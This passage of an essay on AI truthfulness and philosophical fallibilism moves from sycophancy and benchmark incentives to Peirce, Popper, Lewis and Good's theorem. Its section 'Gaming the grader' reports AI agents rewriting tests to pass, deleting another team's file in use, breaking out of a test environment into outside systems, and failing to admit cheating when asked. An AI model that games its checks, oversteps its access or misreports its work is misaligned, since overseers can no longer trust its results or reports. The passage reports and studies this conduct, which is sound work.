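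The index rose by 0.285 after the training. The training worsened the model's estimates of the facts less than its reporting of them, so the main effect was to loosen the connection between the two. Statements that are true but chosen to mislead, such as praise for an investment fund's past returns that leaves out its high risks, also did nearly twice as much damage to the customers' decisions as before.

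These models were small, and their reward put honesty in direct conflict with customer satisfaction, so we can't infer from the figures how often a present-day assistant misleads anyone. The conflict seems milder in ordinary preference data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that in three collections of human preferences, the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and the advantage was often largest where agreeing with the user was appropriate. This helps reconcile Liang's results with Yang's. Preference training moves a model toward whatever the raters reward, and how far that takes it from the truth depends on who the raters are and what they are rating.

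Sycophancy remains measurable in current models. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, from November 2026, scored 17.0 percent on the sycophancy test in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public safety-test record launched in December 2026.

### Why guessing pays

A student who doesn't know an answer on a multiple-choice exam should usually guess, because a blank scores zero. Kalai and colleagues argue that language models are in the same position. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers use such scores to choose between models, data and training methods, so their choices can favor models that guess, even if nobody trains a model on the test itself.

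On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Yet o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy, which counts only correct answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose to state a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. Let p be the model's probability of being right. Under ordinary grading, answering has an expected score of p, which is never worse than the 0 points for abstaining. If a wrong answer costs L points, the expected score is

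p − (1 − p)L,

which is above 0 only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). So an examiner who wants the model to answer only when it is more than t confident should set L = t/(1 − t).

With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints it as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) If a model is 60 percent sure, its expected score for answering is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should say "I don't know". Under ordinary grading, with the same evidence, its expected score would be 0.6 points, so it should guess.

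The penalty for wrong answers also gives the model more reason to investigate. Suppose a search would raise the model's chance of being right from 60 to 90 percent. Under ordinary grading, the search adds 0.3 points to the expected score, because the model could have guessed anyway. With the three-point penalty, the model would abstain and score zero without the search, but would expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points with it, so the search adds twice as much. Right-or-wrong grading thus weakens the incentive to investigate as well as to admit ignorance.

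Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried the idea on four leading models of late 2025, using a simple safeguard. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced the number of correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated how errors would count, the safeguard improved the score of every model at every penalty. (If there was no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

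Even when told the penalty, the models were not good judges of their own ignorance. They abstained more as the threshold rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, Kalai and colleagues found that all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. The experiment supports the claim that accuracy scores discourage a useful safeguard. Because it changed the instructions and not the training, it doesn't establish how much less a model would hallucinate if its developers had used different scores from the start.

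Models still differ greatly in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, measures this with a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either got wrong or declined. The website Live in the Future reports the rates for three leading models of spring 2026: 86 percent for GPT-5.5, 50 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. A model can know a lot and still have a high rate, because the rate excludes the questions it got right.

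### Scoring honest probabilities

A penalty with a threshold still shows only whether the model is confident enough to answer. A finer method is to ask the model for a probability and apply the Brier score, which is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower scores are better.

Suppose the doctor has a credence of 0.7 that the water is contaminated. If she reports 0.7, she loses (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it is contaminated and 0.7² = 0.49 if it isn't. Her expected loss is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates and reports 1, she loses nothing if she is right and 1 if she is wrong, so her expected loss is 0.30. Reporting 0.5 to be on the safe side gives 0.25. In general, someone with credence p who reports q has an expected loss of

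p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The second term is zero only if q equals p, so honesty is the best policy whatever she believes.

The first term, p(1 − p), is smaller when p is closer to 0 or 1, so calibration alone doesn't minimize the loss. If it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who always announces a 30 percent chance of rain is calibrated, but his average loss is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 a day. Suppose he starts to examine the sky and can now say 90 percent on a quarter of the days and 10 percent on the rest. His forecasts still average 30 percent, but if he is calibrated at both levels, his average loss falls to 0.09. He needs evidence to tell these days apart, so he can lower his Brier score by investigating.

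Scoring a model's answers against outcomes doesn't guide its choice of what to investigate. The model could get an almost perfect score by sticking to questions such as whether Paris is in France. Developers also need to know the outcomes to compute the score. They can easily find out whether it rained yesterday, but it is hard to find out what causes an unexplained disease.

### Answers a program can check

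The case that training rewards truth is strongest when the answers can be checked. If the correct answer is 14, a model earns the reward only by answering 14, even if the user hopes for 15.

This training can also reward better ways of reaching an answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, which the same company trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, spells out the word, considers each letter and arrives at 1. It has a method for finding the answer, so it doesn't need to remember it, and the method also works on words whose letters nobody has counted in print. Training a model to predict existing text would be less likely to reward such a method.

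How closely the reward follows truth depends on what the program checks. If it compares only the final number with a stored solution, a lucky guess earns as much as sound reasoning, and a model that is unsure should still guess. The program may then select for true answers without selecting for the good grounds that knowledge requires. For a formal proof, the model has to write every step in a language that a proof checker can read, and the checker accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. A guess at the conclusion earns nothing without an argument for it, so the checker rewards the model for having good grounds as well as for being right.

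Even here, the checker establishes only that the formal statement follows. If somebody mistranslates a mathematician's question into the formal language, a model can earn the full reward for proving something she didn't ask. This kind of mismatch can arise more easily with computer programs, because tests usually try only some of the possible inputs.

The effect may also be limited to questions that a program can check. Two of the models that Yang and colleagues studied had a final stage of training on checkable answers, and sycophancy was higher after this stage in five of six comparisons. Most of the increases were slight, but one model's rate of agreement with users' opinions rose from about 82 to 94 percent. Learning to get mathematics right evidently didn't teach these models to resist a user's opinion about politics. Many of the doctor's questions are like the political ones, because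 no program can mark her answer when she gives it.

### Gaming the grader

A model trained to pass a check can learn to pass it without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, if an agent can edit the file that contains a program's tests, it can rewrite the tests so that they pass. The reward then no longer depends on whether the program works.

Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat in this way on ordinary tasks. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports that each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. Among 20 models, the rates range from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.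 InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a news report in Ukrainian, gives 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0 percent.

Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that they don't end up in training data, so the best models are less likely to have simply learned the tests. The low cheating rates suggest that an agent can be very capable without cheating habitually. But companies don't publish enough about their training to explain why one model cheats so much more than another. InternetUA also mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

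An agent can cheat in this sense without failing to aim at truth. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams, and it deleted a large file that another team was still using. That is bad conduct, but the agent didn't get any fact wrong. InternetUA reports that in July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The break-in was also bad conduct, but the agents may still have been seeking the truth.

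We could test whether such an agent wants the truth or the score by putting a mistake in the answer key that the agent can recognize from its own work. An agent that wants the truth will keep its own answer and perhaps report the mistake, while one that wants the score will copy the key. Rewarding agreement with the key selects for copying, even though the developers wrote the key to reward correct answers.

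Asking an agent what it did may not reveal that it cheated. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports how often several models cheated when the British government's AI Security Institute ran each of them 475 times on cybersecurity tasks. The rates included 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4 and 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. When the institute asked models afterward whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, they didn't consistently acknowledge cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. But if a grader rewards an agent for a convincing report as well as a passing result, the agent has a reason to leave the cheating out.

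## Fallibilism and whether inquiry ever ends

No way of checking a belief is perfect. If the doctor sends a sample of grain to a laboratory, the technicians may mix it up with another, and a second laboratory could make the same mistake. Most philosophers think she can know something without ruling out every possible error. If she had to rule them all out, she would never know what causes the disease or have a good reason to stop looking.

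### What fallibilists believe

Fallibilism is the view that one can know something, or reasonably believe it, on grounds that do not rule out error. Suppose the doctor finds mold in the grain of every household with the disease and no household without it. Damp might cause both the mold and the disease, so her evidence doesn't guarantee that the mold causes the disease. But if it does, and her evidence is good enough, a fallibilist can say that she knows it does.

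The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism* states a broader thesis, that every belief is at best fallibly justified. The thesis doesn't imply that any belief is false, and it doesn't follow from the fact that most truths could have been otherwise. Australia might have had no kangaroos, but that doesn't determine how good anyone's evidence for them is. Valid inference doesn't remove fallibility. A man who believes that he is a living Superman can validly infer that he is alive, but the inference gives him no better grounds for that conclusion than he had for thinking he was Superman.

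Skeptics start from much the same point and reach a different conclusion:

1. Nobody's evidence rules out every possibility of error.
2. Knowing something requires evidence that rules out every possibility of error.
3. So nobody knows anything.

Fallibilists accept the first premise and reject the second.

Fallibilism also differs from modesty. Norton (2026), in *Empiricism, Epistemology and the Gettier Problem*, quotes a loose use of the word to mean being open to the possibility of error and willing to hear arguments against one's beliefs. People, including skeptics, can have this attitude whatever their theory of knowledge, and a philosopher who has long defended fallibilism may still lack it.

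Norton thinks the evidence itself is a more important source of fallibility than poor eyesight, faulty memory or prejudice. Even if the doctor had examined every past outbreak without a mistake, the next one could have a different cause. In *Inductive Fallibilism*, he imagines a "Library of Truth" that holds every contingent truth (one that could have been false) we are certain of, and the library is empty.

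Norton concludes that knowledge should require only strong support from the evidence, not truth. Most fallibilists still require truth, and they seem to be right. The doctor can check whether her belief is true only by looking at evidence, but if she had excellent evidence for the wrong cause, we would say that she only thought she knew the cause.

### Peirce on doubt and the settling of opinion

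The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce coined the term "fallibilism" in the nineteenth century. In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), he described doubt as an irritation and inquiry as the struggle to get rid of it. He considered a belief to be a habit that guides action.

Peirce thought that only real doubt could start an inquiry, and that putting a sentence into the form of a question doesn't make anyone doubt it. He was replying to philosophers who recommended beginning by questioning everything. An inquirer can therefore start from whatever she doesn't doubt, without first proving it, even if she accepts, as a fallibilist does, that it could be wrong. A doctor, for example, can take for granted that her thermometer works, even though she might later find out that it doesn't.

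Peirce also claimed that the only object of inquiry is to settle opinion. He wrote that we may imagine we want a true opinion, but a firm belief satisfies us whether or not it is true. He considered the objection that there are easier ways to settle an opinion than investigating. A friend once begged him not to read a certain newspaper, in case its fallacies turned him against free trade. Peirce called this way of protecting a belief the method of tenacity. He thought it fails in practice because people keep meeting others who disagree with them, and start to think those opinions may be as good as their own. A state can try to prevent this by silencing dissent, which he called the method of authority. He argued that only the method of science succeeds in the long run, because it settles questions by something that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks.

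Peirce was probably wrong that inquirers want only a firm belief. The doctor would refuse a pill that would make her certain the water was to blame. Peirce could reply that she would refuse because she doubts that the pill leads to beliefs she can rely on, and he did say that such reflections make people reject a belief. But then she wants a belief that will stay settled when she considers how she came by it, which is close to wanting a true one. The surgeon who double-checks which kidney to remove is another difficulty for Peirce, because she inquires without any real doubt.

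In 1898 Peirce proposed a rule that he thought deserved a place on every wall of the city of philosophy: "Do not block the way of inquiry." Among the ways of blocking it, he listed asserting that something is absolutely certain and maintaining that something can never be known. The rule thus counts against both dogmatists and skeptics, since both give people a reason to stop looking.

### Popper on conjecture and refutation

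Popper went further than Peirce and held that evidence never justifies a theory, even fallibly. He argued from logic that no number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, while a single black swan proves that they aren't. He concluded that scientists should propose bold conjectures and try as hard as they can to refute them. Popper called a theory that survives severe tests "corroborated", but he meant this only as a report on its past performance and denied that it made the theory more probable.

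This describes well what the doctor does when she tests the water and rules it out. It is less helpful when she has to act, such as when the mold theory has survived every test and she must decide whether to destroy the grain. Popper said that it is rational to rely on the best-tested theory, but it is hard to see why if past tests give no reason to expect anything about the future. Critics have long argued that he needed the inductive support he claimed to do without.

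Refutations are also fallible. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus departed from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. They kept the theory and guessed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Mercury also strayed from its calculated path, and astronomers looked for another planet but never found one. This time Newton's theory was at fault. Popper knew that a prediction depends on many assumptions and that observers can make mistakes. He compared science to a building on piles driven into a swamp, which go deep enough to carry the structure for now but never reach solid ground.

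### "I know it, but I might be wrong"

Fallibilists have trouble stating their view in the first person. If the doctor said "I know it's the mold, but it might not be the mold", her colleagues would probably think she hadn't made up her mind. In *Elusive knowledge*, Lewis (1996) thought this awkwardness revealed something about knowledge. He asked contented fallibilists to listen afresh to "He knows, yet he has not eliminated all possibilities of error" and admit that it sounds wrong. He considered fallibilism mad, but less intrusively so than skepticism.

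Lewis hoped to avoid both. When someone in a bar says that every glass is empty, she means the glasses at her table. Lewis proposed that "every" works the same way in the definition of knowledge. A person knows something if her evidence eliminates every possibility in which it is false, except those we are properly ignoring. Her evidence eliminates a possibility if she would have had different experiences or memories in it. In the hospital, we can properly ignore the possibility that a demon is deceiving the doctor, so she knows that the mold is to blame. Once somebody mentions the demon in a philosophy seminar, we can no longer ignore it, and it becomes false to say that she knows.

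Norton objects that no such rules could lead anyone infallibly to the truth. Lewis guarantees truth by a rule that we may never properly ignore the possibility that is actually the case. But as Lewis pointed out, a person may be unable to tell whether she is breaking this rule. So his account lets us call knowledge infallible, but it gives the doctor no more security than fallibilism does.

Other philosophers have tried to explain why the sentence sounds bad without giving up fallible knowledge. Patrick Rysiew suggested that it can be true but misleading, because people normally mention a possibility of error only when they think it worth taking seriously. Jason Stanley thought that the sentence is nearly always false but that fallibilists don't need to assert it. On his view, "it might not be the mold" roughly means that nothing the speaker knows rules this out. If she knows it's the mold,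 something she knows does rule it out. But fallibilists claim only that her evidence doesn't guarantee that it's the mold. Trent Dougherty and Rysiew replied that the sentence does express fallibilism, since "might" concerns evidence, and that only its conversational effect is odd.

In *Concessive Knowledge Attributions and Fallibilism*, Littlejohn finds problems with both replies and offers his own defense of fallibilism. Stoutenburg argues in *Concessive Knowledge Attributions Cannot Be Explained Pragmatically* that explanations like Rysiew's fail and that the sentences are real contradictions.

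Worsnip (2015), in *Possibly False Knowledge*, noticed that adding "I think" makes the sentence acceptable, as in "I think I know that it's six o'clock, but my clock could be broken, so it's possible that it isn't." This is a problem for Stanley, because if "it's possible that it isn't" implied "I don't know that it is", the speaker would be saying both that she thinks she knows and that she doesn't. Worsnip's explanation is that someone who asserts "I know it's six" removes from the conversation every possibility in which it isn't six, so she can't go on to mention one, while "I think I know" doesn't remove them. So although the sentence without "I think" is always false, a person can know something that is, for her, possibly false.

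Davis (2023), in *Epistemic Possibility, Concessive Knowledge Attributions, and Fallibilism*, rejects this explanation and holds that the sentence contradicts itself, but he still thinks people can know things on grounds that don't entail them. Stanley, Worsnip and Davis disagree about what "possible" means, but each can treat the sentence as false and still allow knowledge on fallible grounds. The sentence's oddness therefore doesn't establish that knowledge must be infallible.

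### Errors about what could not be false

People make mistakes in arithmetic, so they are fallible about it. But truths of arithmetic, such as that two and two make four, couldn't have been otherwise, so a correct belief in one couldn't have been false. Being fallible about something therefore can't mean that one's belief could have been false.

Lewis's definition has a version of this problem. No possibility conflicts with a mathematical truth, so evidence has nothing to eliminate, and the definition implies that everybody already knows all of mathematics. Lewis set this aside as a problem about recognizing the same proposition under different descriptions, though mathematicians spend their working lives on that problem.

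The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the fallibility lies in how a person arrives at the belief. Someone who works out in her head that 17 × 24 is 408 has a belief that couldn't be false, but her method sometimes gives her wrong answers to similar problems. Likewise, a child may believe that two and two make four only because a teacher said so, and the teacher may be wrong about much else.

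It isn't always clear how to describe the method. "Mental arithmetic" sometimes leads to errors, but "mental arithmetic as she did it for 17 × 24 this morning" did not. Philosophers call this the generality problem and haven't agreed on a solution. It probably doesn't undermine fallibilism about mathematics, since nobody would seriously assess a person's arithmetic by a description that fits only one calculation.

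### The author who expects mistakes

In the preface to a 1952 textbook, the mathematician Raymond Wilder apologized for its errors. The 1982 reprint had three pages of corrections, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*. D. C. Makinson pointed out in 1965 that such an apology is paradoxical. Wilder reasonably believed each statement in his book, but he also reasonably believed that at least one was false, so his beliefs couldn't all be true.

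Probability explains how he got into this position. Suppose a book makes 100 independent claims and each is 99 percent likely to be true. The probability that they are all true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. So the author should be confident of each claim and should also think that the book probably contains a mistake. For the whole book to be more likely right than wrong, each claim would have to be over 99.3 percent likely. (If the claims weren't independent, for example because they all came from the same data, the errors might cluster and the chance of a perfect book could be higher.)

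The paradox depends on the principle that a person who rationally believes each of two things may rationally believe both. Henry Kyburg rejected this principle because of a similar puzzle about lotteries. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket is 99 percent likely to lose, but it would be absurd to conclude that they will all lose. Harman (1973), in *Thought, Selections*, agreed that it isn't obviously irrational to have beliefs that one knows to be inconsistent, but he found it paradoxical to believe of every ticket that it will lose. He concluded that belief must be something other than a high degree of confidence.

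If inconsistency is tolerable, why should anyone change her mind when she discovers a contradiction? Kyburg could answer that it depends on how many beliefs are involved. If three claims are independent and each 99 percent likely, the probability that all three are true is about 0.97, so she would be surprised to learn that at least one is false, and she would have only three claims to check. With 100 such claims, she already expected at least one to be false, and confirming this hardly tells her which.

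This works less well in mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a student who has to pick 100 truths of logic from a list that also contains contradictions. He believes each of his answers, but modestly thinks that at least one is wrong. If he is right about that, he believes a contradiction, because all the wrong answers on the list are contradictions. If his answers are all correct, his belief that one is wrong is a contradiction. He still seems perfectly reasonable. Standard probability theory can't represent his doubt, since it gives every truth of logic probability 1.

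The preface paradox shows that an author can have good reason to keep checking a book even when no single claim in it looks doubtful. If she raised the probability of each of its 100 claims from 99 to 99.9 percent, the chance that the book has no mistakes would rise from about 37 to about 90 percent.

### Kripke's dogmatism paradox

Saul Kripke discovered an argument that knowledge entitles people to ignore evidence. Suppose a woman knows her car is in the parking lot, and a reliable colleague is about to tell her that he saw a car just like it towed away.

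1. She knows that her car is in the lot.
2. If it is in the lot, any evidence that it isn't must be misleading.
3. So she knows that any such evidence is misleading.
4. She may disregard evidence that she knows is misleading.
5. So she may disregard what Doug tells her.

By the same reasoning she could dismiss a call from the towing company, and even the empty space where she parked.

Harman published the paradox in 1973 and replied that it leaves out how new evidence changes what a person knows. Before Doug speaks, she knows that any evidence against her belief would be misleading. After he speaks, she may no longer know where her car is. If so, she also no longer knows that his report is misleading, and she has no right to ignore it. So a person can lose knowledge by learning something new, without forgetting anything.

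Most epistemologists accepted this reply, but it leaves two gaps. Kripke pointed out that a quick-thinking dogmatist could act while he still knows, to make sure he never sees the contrary evidence. Peirce's friend similarly argued that Peirce shouldn't read the newspaper, because free trade was the true doctrine and Peirce didn't want to believe anything false.

Harman's reply also doesn't cover evidence too weak to destroy knowledge. If someone knows that a coin is fair, a modest run of heads won't change that, so she still knows that the run is misleading. Yet it would be dogmatic to give the run no weight. Simpson (2024), in *The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone*, reports Maria Lasonen-Aarnio's argument that Harman's followers must then say that a person should respond to evidence she knows to be misleading, a conclusion Lasonen-Aarnio finds bizarre.

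Simpson prefers to reject step 3. In his example, Elena knows that she has an exam tomorrow because her teacher said so. But she realizes that if her trustworthy friend Bobbie told her it had been canceled, she couldn't reasonably dismiss the news. So she isn't in a position to know that all evidence against the exam would be misleading. This fits how people think about exams. The drawback is that Simpson has to say Elena can know there is an exam without being able to know something that follows from it, namely that any evidence against the exam is misleading.

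Rejecting step 4 seems better. If the woman is 97 percent sure that her car is in the lot, she can be only 97 percent sure that evidence against this is misleading, since evidence against a claim is misleading exactly when the claim is true. She may know both that the car is there and that such evidence is misleading, but she knows them fallibly, and the remaining 3 percent is a reason to give Doug's report some weight. Lasonen-Aarnio's case sounds bizarre only if we assume that knowing something leaves no room for doubt.

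Scientists face the weak-evidence problem when they discard data. When Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron using tiny droplets, he left out some drops whose results were far from the value he expected. In 1978, Gerald Holton found in Millikan's notebooks how much he had left out. Rachel Fraser thinks this way of cleaning data is viciously circular. A defender can compare it to doing a jigsaw puzzle with stray pieces from another box, where it is reasonable to set the strays aside once most of the pieces fit together. But the comparison works only if the remaining data would have agreed without the scientist's help, and readers can judge that only if they see all the data, including what was discarded.

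### Whether there is a last answer

Particular inquiries obviously end. If the doctor wants to know whether a jar contains mold, she can look, and her inquiry may end there. It is less clear whether inquiry as a whole is heading toward an end.

Peirce thought inquiry does end, in an ideal sense. In 1878 he explained truth as the opinion on which everyone who investigates will ultimately agree. Investigators may start from very different views, but he thought the evidence would bring them to the same one if they went on long enough. His claim is conditional, so it sets no date, and human beings may die out before investigation gets that far.

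Lost facts are a problem for this view. Either it rained on a certain hill on a certain morning ten thousand years ago or it didn't, but there may be no trace left for anyone to find. Peirce answered that we can never be sure a question would stay unanswered forever. That is a reason not to give up on a question, but it doesn't show that every question has an answer we could reach.

A short proof that Frederic Fitch published in 1963 makes the problem worse. Suppose it did rain on that hill and nobody ever knows it. Then "it rained there and nobody ever knows that it did" is true. But nobody could know this statement, because anyone who knew it would know that it rained, which would make the second half false. So if there is a truth that nobody ever knows, there is also a truth that nobody *could* know. Anyone who thinks that every truth is discoverable therefore has to hold that every truth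 will be discovered, which is hard to believe.

Popper didn't expect a final theory, but he thought science could get closer to the truth. In 1963 he proposed a definition of "truthlikeness". Theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A has all of B's true consequences, has no false consequences that B lacks, and has either more true consequences or fewer false ones. But in 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, by this definition, no false theory can be closer to the truth than another theory.

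The proof takes a few lines. Let *f* be a false consequence of A.

- Suppose A has a true consequence *t* that B lacks. Then A also implies "*f* and *t*", which is false. B can't imply it, because B doesn't imply *t*. So A has a false consequence that B lacks.
- Suppose instead that B has a false consequence *g* that A lacks. Then B also implies "if *f* then *g*", which counts as true in standard logic because *f* is false. A can't imply it, because A implies *f* and would then imply *g*. So B has a true consequence that A lacks.

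Either way, A does not meet the definition. Yet someone who says the Sun has nine planets is surely closer to the truth than someone who says it has fifty.

Later philosophers tried to measure how far a theory is from the truth, for example by counting its errors. Miller objected that the count depends on the words we use. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. One forecaster says it is cold, rainy and windy, which is one error. Another says it is cold, dry and still, which is three. Now call weather "Minnesotan" if it is hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is hot and windy or cold and still. In these terms, the weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. The first forecast is now cold, not Minnesotan and not Arizonan, which is three errors. The second is cold, Minnesotan and Arizonan, which is one.

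Most people would reply that "rainy" describes weather better than "Minnesotan", though it is hard to say why without appealing to what we want to know. That suggests that we should compare theories with respect to a question. If somebody wants to know where Mercury will be next year, Einstein's theory is closer to the truth than Newton's because it predicts the planet's position more accurately. We can say that without a measure of how far each theory as a whole is from the truth.

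Another old argument holds that inquiry can't end because, as Kant observed, every answer raises new questions. If the doctor finds that mold causes the disease, she can ask which poison it produces, why it appeared this year and why some families who ate the grain stayed well. In *Fallibilism*, Rescher (1998) similarly treats the claims of theoretical science as estimates that are always provisional.

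The argument is plausible for science as a whole, but new questions don't undo old answers. The doctor asked what was causing the disease, and she found out. Discoveries can also make questions disappear. Before Kepler, astronomers compared rival systems of circles upon circles to describe the planets' paths. After he found that the paths are ellipses, nobody had to ask which system was right. So it isn't obvious that the number of open questions always grows.

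### What evidence is worth

A finite inquirer can't wait for the end of inquiry, so she has to decide when to stop. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain assumptions, only the time, money or other resources needed to get more evidence should stop her. If getting evidence uses no resources, a person who will respond to it rationally can never expect to do worse by looking at it before she decides.

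Let U(a) be the utility of an action a, and let e be a possible result of looking. Then

Σ P(e) · max E[U(a) | e] ≥ max E[U(a)],

where the sum is over the possible results and each maximum is over the available actions. The left side is what she expects if she looks and then picks the best action in light of the result. The right side is what she expects if she picks the best action now. The left side can't be smaller, because she could always look, ignore the result and do what she would have done anyway. It is larger if some result that could occur would make a different action better.

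Suppose the doctor has a credence of 0.6 that mold causes the disease and must say whether it does. She can run a test that comes out positive 90 percent of the time if mold is the cause and 30 percent of the time if it isn't. The table gives the probability of each combination.

| | Mold is the cause | Mold is not the cause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| Negative test | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.34 |

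Her credence should rise to 0.54/0.66, or about 0.82, if the test is positive, and fall to 0.06/0.34, or about 0.18, if it is negative. Without the test, she would say "mold" and be right with probability 0.60. With it, she would say "mold" after a positive result and "not mold" after a negative one, and be right with probability 0.54 + 0.28 = 0.82.

The test can still mislead her. There is a 6 percent chance that mold is the cause but the test is negative, which would lead her to give up a correct answer. But there is a 28 percent chance that the test corrects a wrong answer, so taking it raises her chance of being right by 22 percentage points. Good's theorem is about what she can expect before she sees the result, and doesn't guarantee that she will be better off afterward.

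Evidence has no practical value to the doctor if no result would change what she does. If she had started with a credence of 0.9, even a negative test would have left her at 0.56, and she would still have said it was the mold. But the test would make her credence more accurate on average, lowering her expected Brier score from 0.09 to about 0.07, so she might want the result out of curiosity.

No evidence could change the mind of a person with a credence of exactly 1, so she would see no point in looking for any. But anyone less certain has something to gain from free evidence that bears on the question. This is an answer to Kripke's quick-thinking dogmatist, who knows where his car is but isn't completely certain. He shouldn't expect to do better by avoiding free evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Bob Beddor adds a further point: it is irrational to intend to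 do something one can foresee will be irrational, so the dogmatist shouldn't plan to avoid the evidence either.

### When a finite inquirer should stop

Gathering real evidence takes time, money and attention. If a correct answer is worth 100 points to the doctor and each test deducts 10, the first test is worth running because it raises the expected value of her answer by 22 points. If it is positive, a second test of the same kind, with independent errors, would raise her chance of being right from 0.82 to only about 0.86, which is worth about 4.5 points. If the first test is negative, a second one couldn't change her answer whatever its result, so it would add nothing. In both cases she should stop after the first test, even though she isn't certain, because a second would add less than the 10 points it deducts.

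If lives depended on the answer and a correct one was worth 1,000 points, a second test after a positive result would be worth about 45 points, and she should run it. So two inquirers with the same evidence and the same credence can be right to stop at different times. It doesn't follow that the one with more at stake should believe something different about the mold.

The doctor can't work out the value of every test she might run, because these calculations take time too. If she tried, she would also have to decide how long to spend on them. In his book *Inquiry under Bounds*, David Thorstad argues that we should judge inquirers by how they use their limited time, memory and attention, and that many habits that look like biases are sensible by this standard.

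One such habit is anchoring. People often estimate a number by starting from one they already have and adjusting it. A doctor who wants to know how many people are ill might start from last week's count and adjust it for each report she has heard since. If she stops early, her estimate will be too close to last week's count, which looks like a bias. But each adjustment takes effort and the later ones usually improve the estimate less, so at some point it is rational to stop adjusting and accept the remaining error.

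Thorstad also defends the way people test rules of the form "if A, then B". Suppose the doctor wants to test whether everyone who eats the moldy grain falls ill. Logically, she should question healthy people, because a healthy person who ate the grain would refute the rule. Many people would question the sick instead, although no answer from them could refute it. But if most of the town is healthy and few people ate the grain, a randomly chosen healthy person almost certainly didn't eat it, and the doctor will learn very little from asking. She may learn more from the sick about whether the grain and the illness go together, which is usually what she wants to know.

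Thorstad holds that a rational inquirer takes the step that is best all things considered, and that knowledge and understanding are among the goods that count. This explains why nobody should spend an afternoon counting blades of grass, even though they would gain knowledge. He denies that inquiry has any further, purely epistemic norms.

Alexandra Peláez objects in the symposium that this leaves out what makes an inquiry good as an inquiry. Someone who investigates a conspiracy theory may be wasting her time, but she can still do it well or badly, depending on whether she uses reliable sources and weighs the evidence against her view. Thorstad replies that his view is compatible with this, because an inquiry can be good of its kind even if no special sort of rationality requires people to conduct it.

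Z Quanbeck raises a different worry. If a rational inquirer always has to do what is best, almost everybody is irrational almost all the time, since people who read about celebrities could be learning how to help others. That would undermine Thorstad's aim of showing that ordinary inquirers are often rational. Quanbeck would add separate standards, by which a person can be epistemically rational in investigating a trivial question. Thorstad thinks these would only create more demands. The philosopher Derek Parfit used to read philosophy while brushing his teeth, and Thorstad doesn't want epistemic rationality to require the same of him.

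Quanbeck is right that whether someone investigated well is a different question from whether she should have spent her time investigating. But we can ask both without requiring anyone to learn as much as possible, and Thorstad's reply to Peláez already allows for this. His account also doesn't require the doctor to find the best moment to stop. He points out that people can often identify a good option when they can't identify the best one.

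Ending the inquiry also doesn't commit the doctor to her answer for good. Once she has enough evidence about the mold, she should have the grain destroyed and get on with treating her patients. But if people who have eaten only clean grain fall ill the following winter, she has a reason to reopen the inquiry.

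## Challenging one's own beliefs and intellectual honesty

People who have eaten only clean grain may fall ill next winter. The doctor will then reopen her inquiry only if she counts the new cases as evidence against her answer. She has motives not to, because she told every family in town that the mold was to blame, and the miller lost a year's income as a result. She could decide that the new patients have a different disease, or that they ate moldy grain and forgot. Either explanation might be true, but she may accept it only because it protects her theory.

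Intellectual honesty is the disposition not to mislead oneself or others about what the evidence supports, so a doctor who never lies could still lack it.

### Sincerity, accuracy and humility

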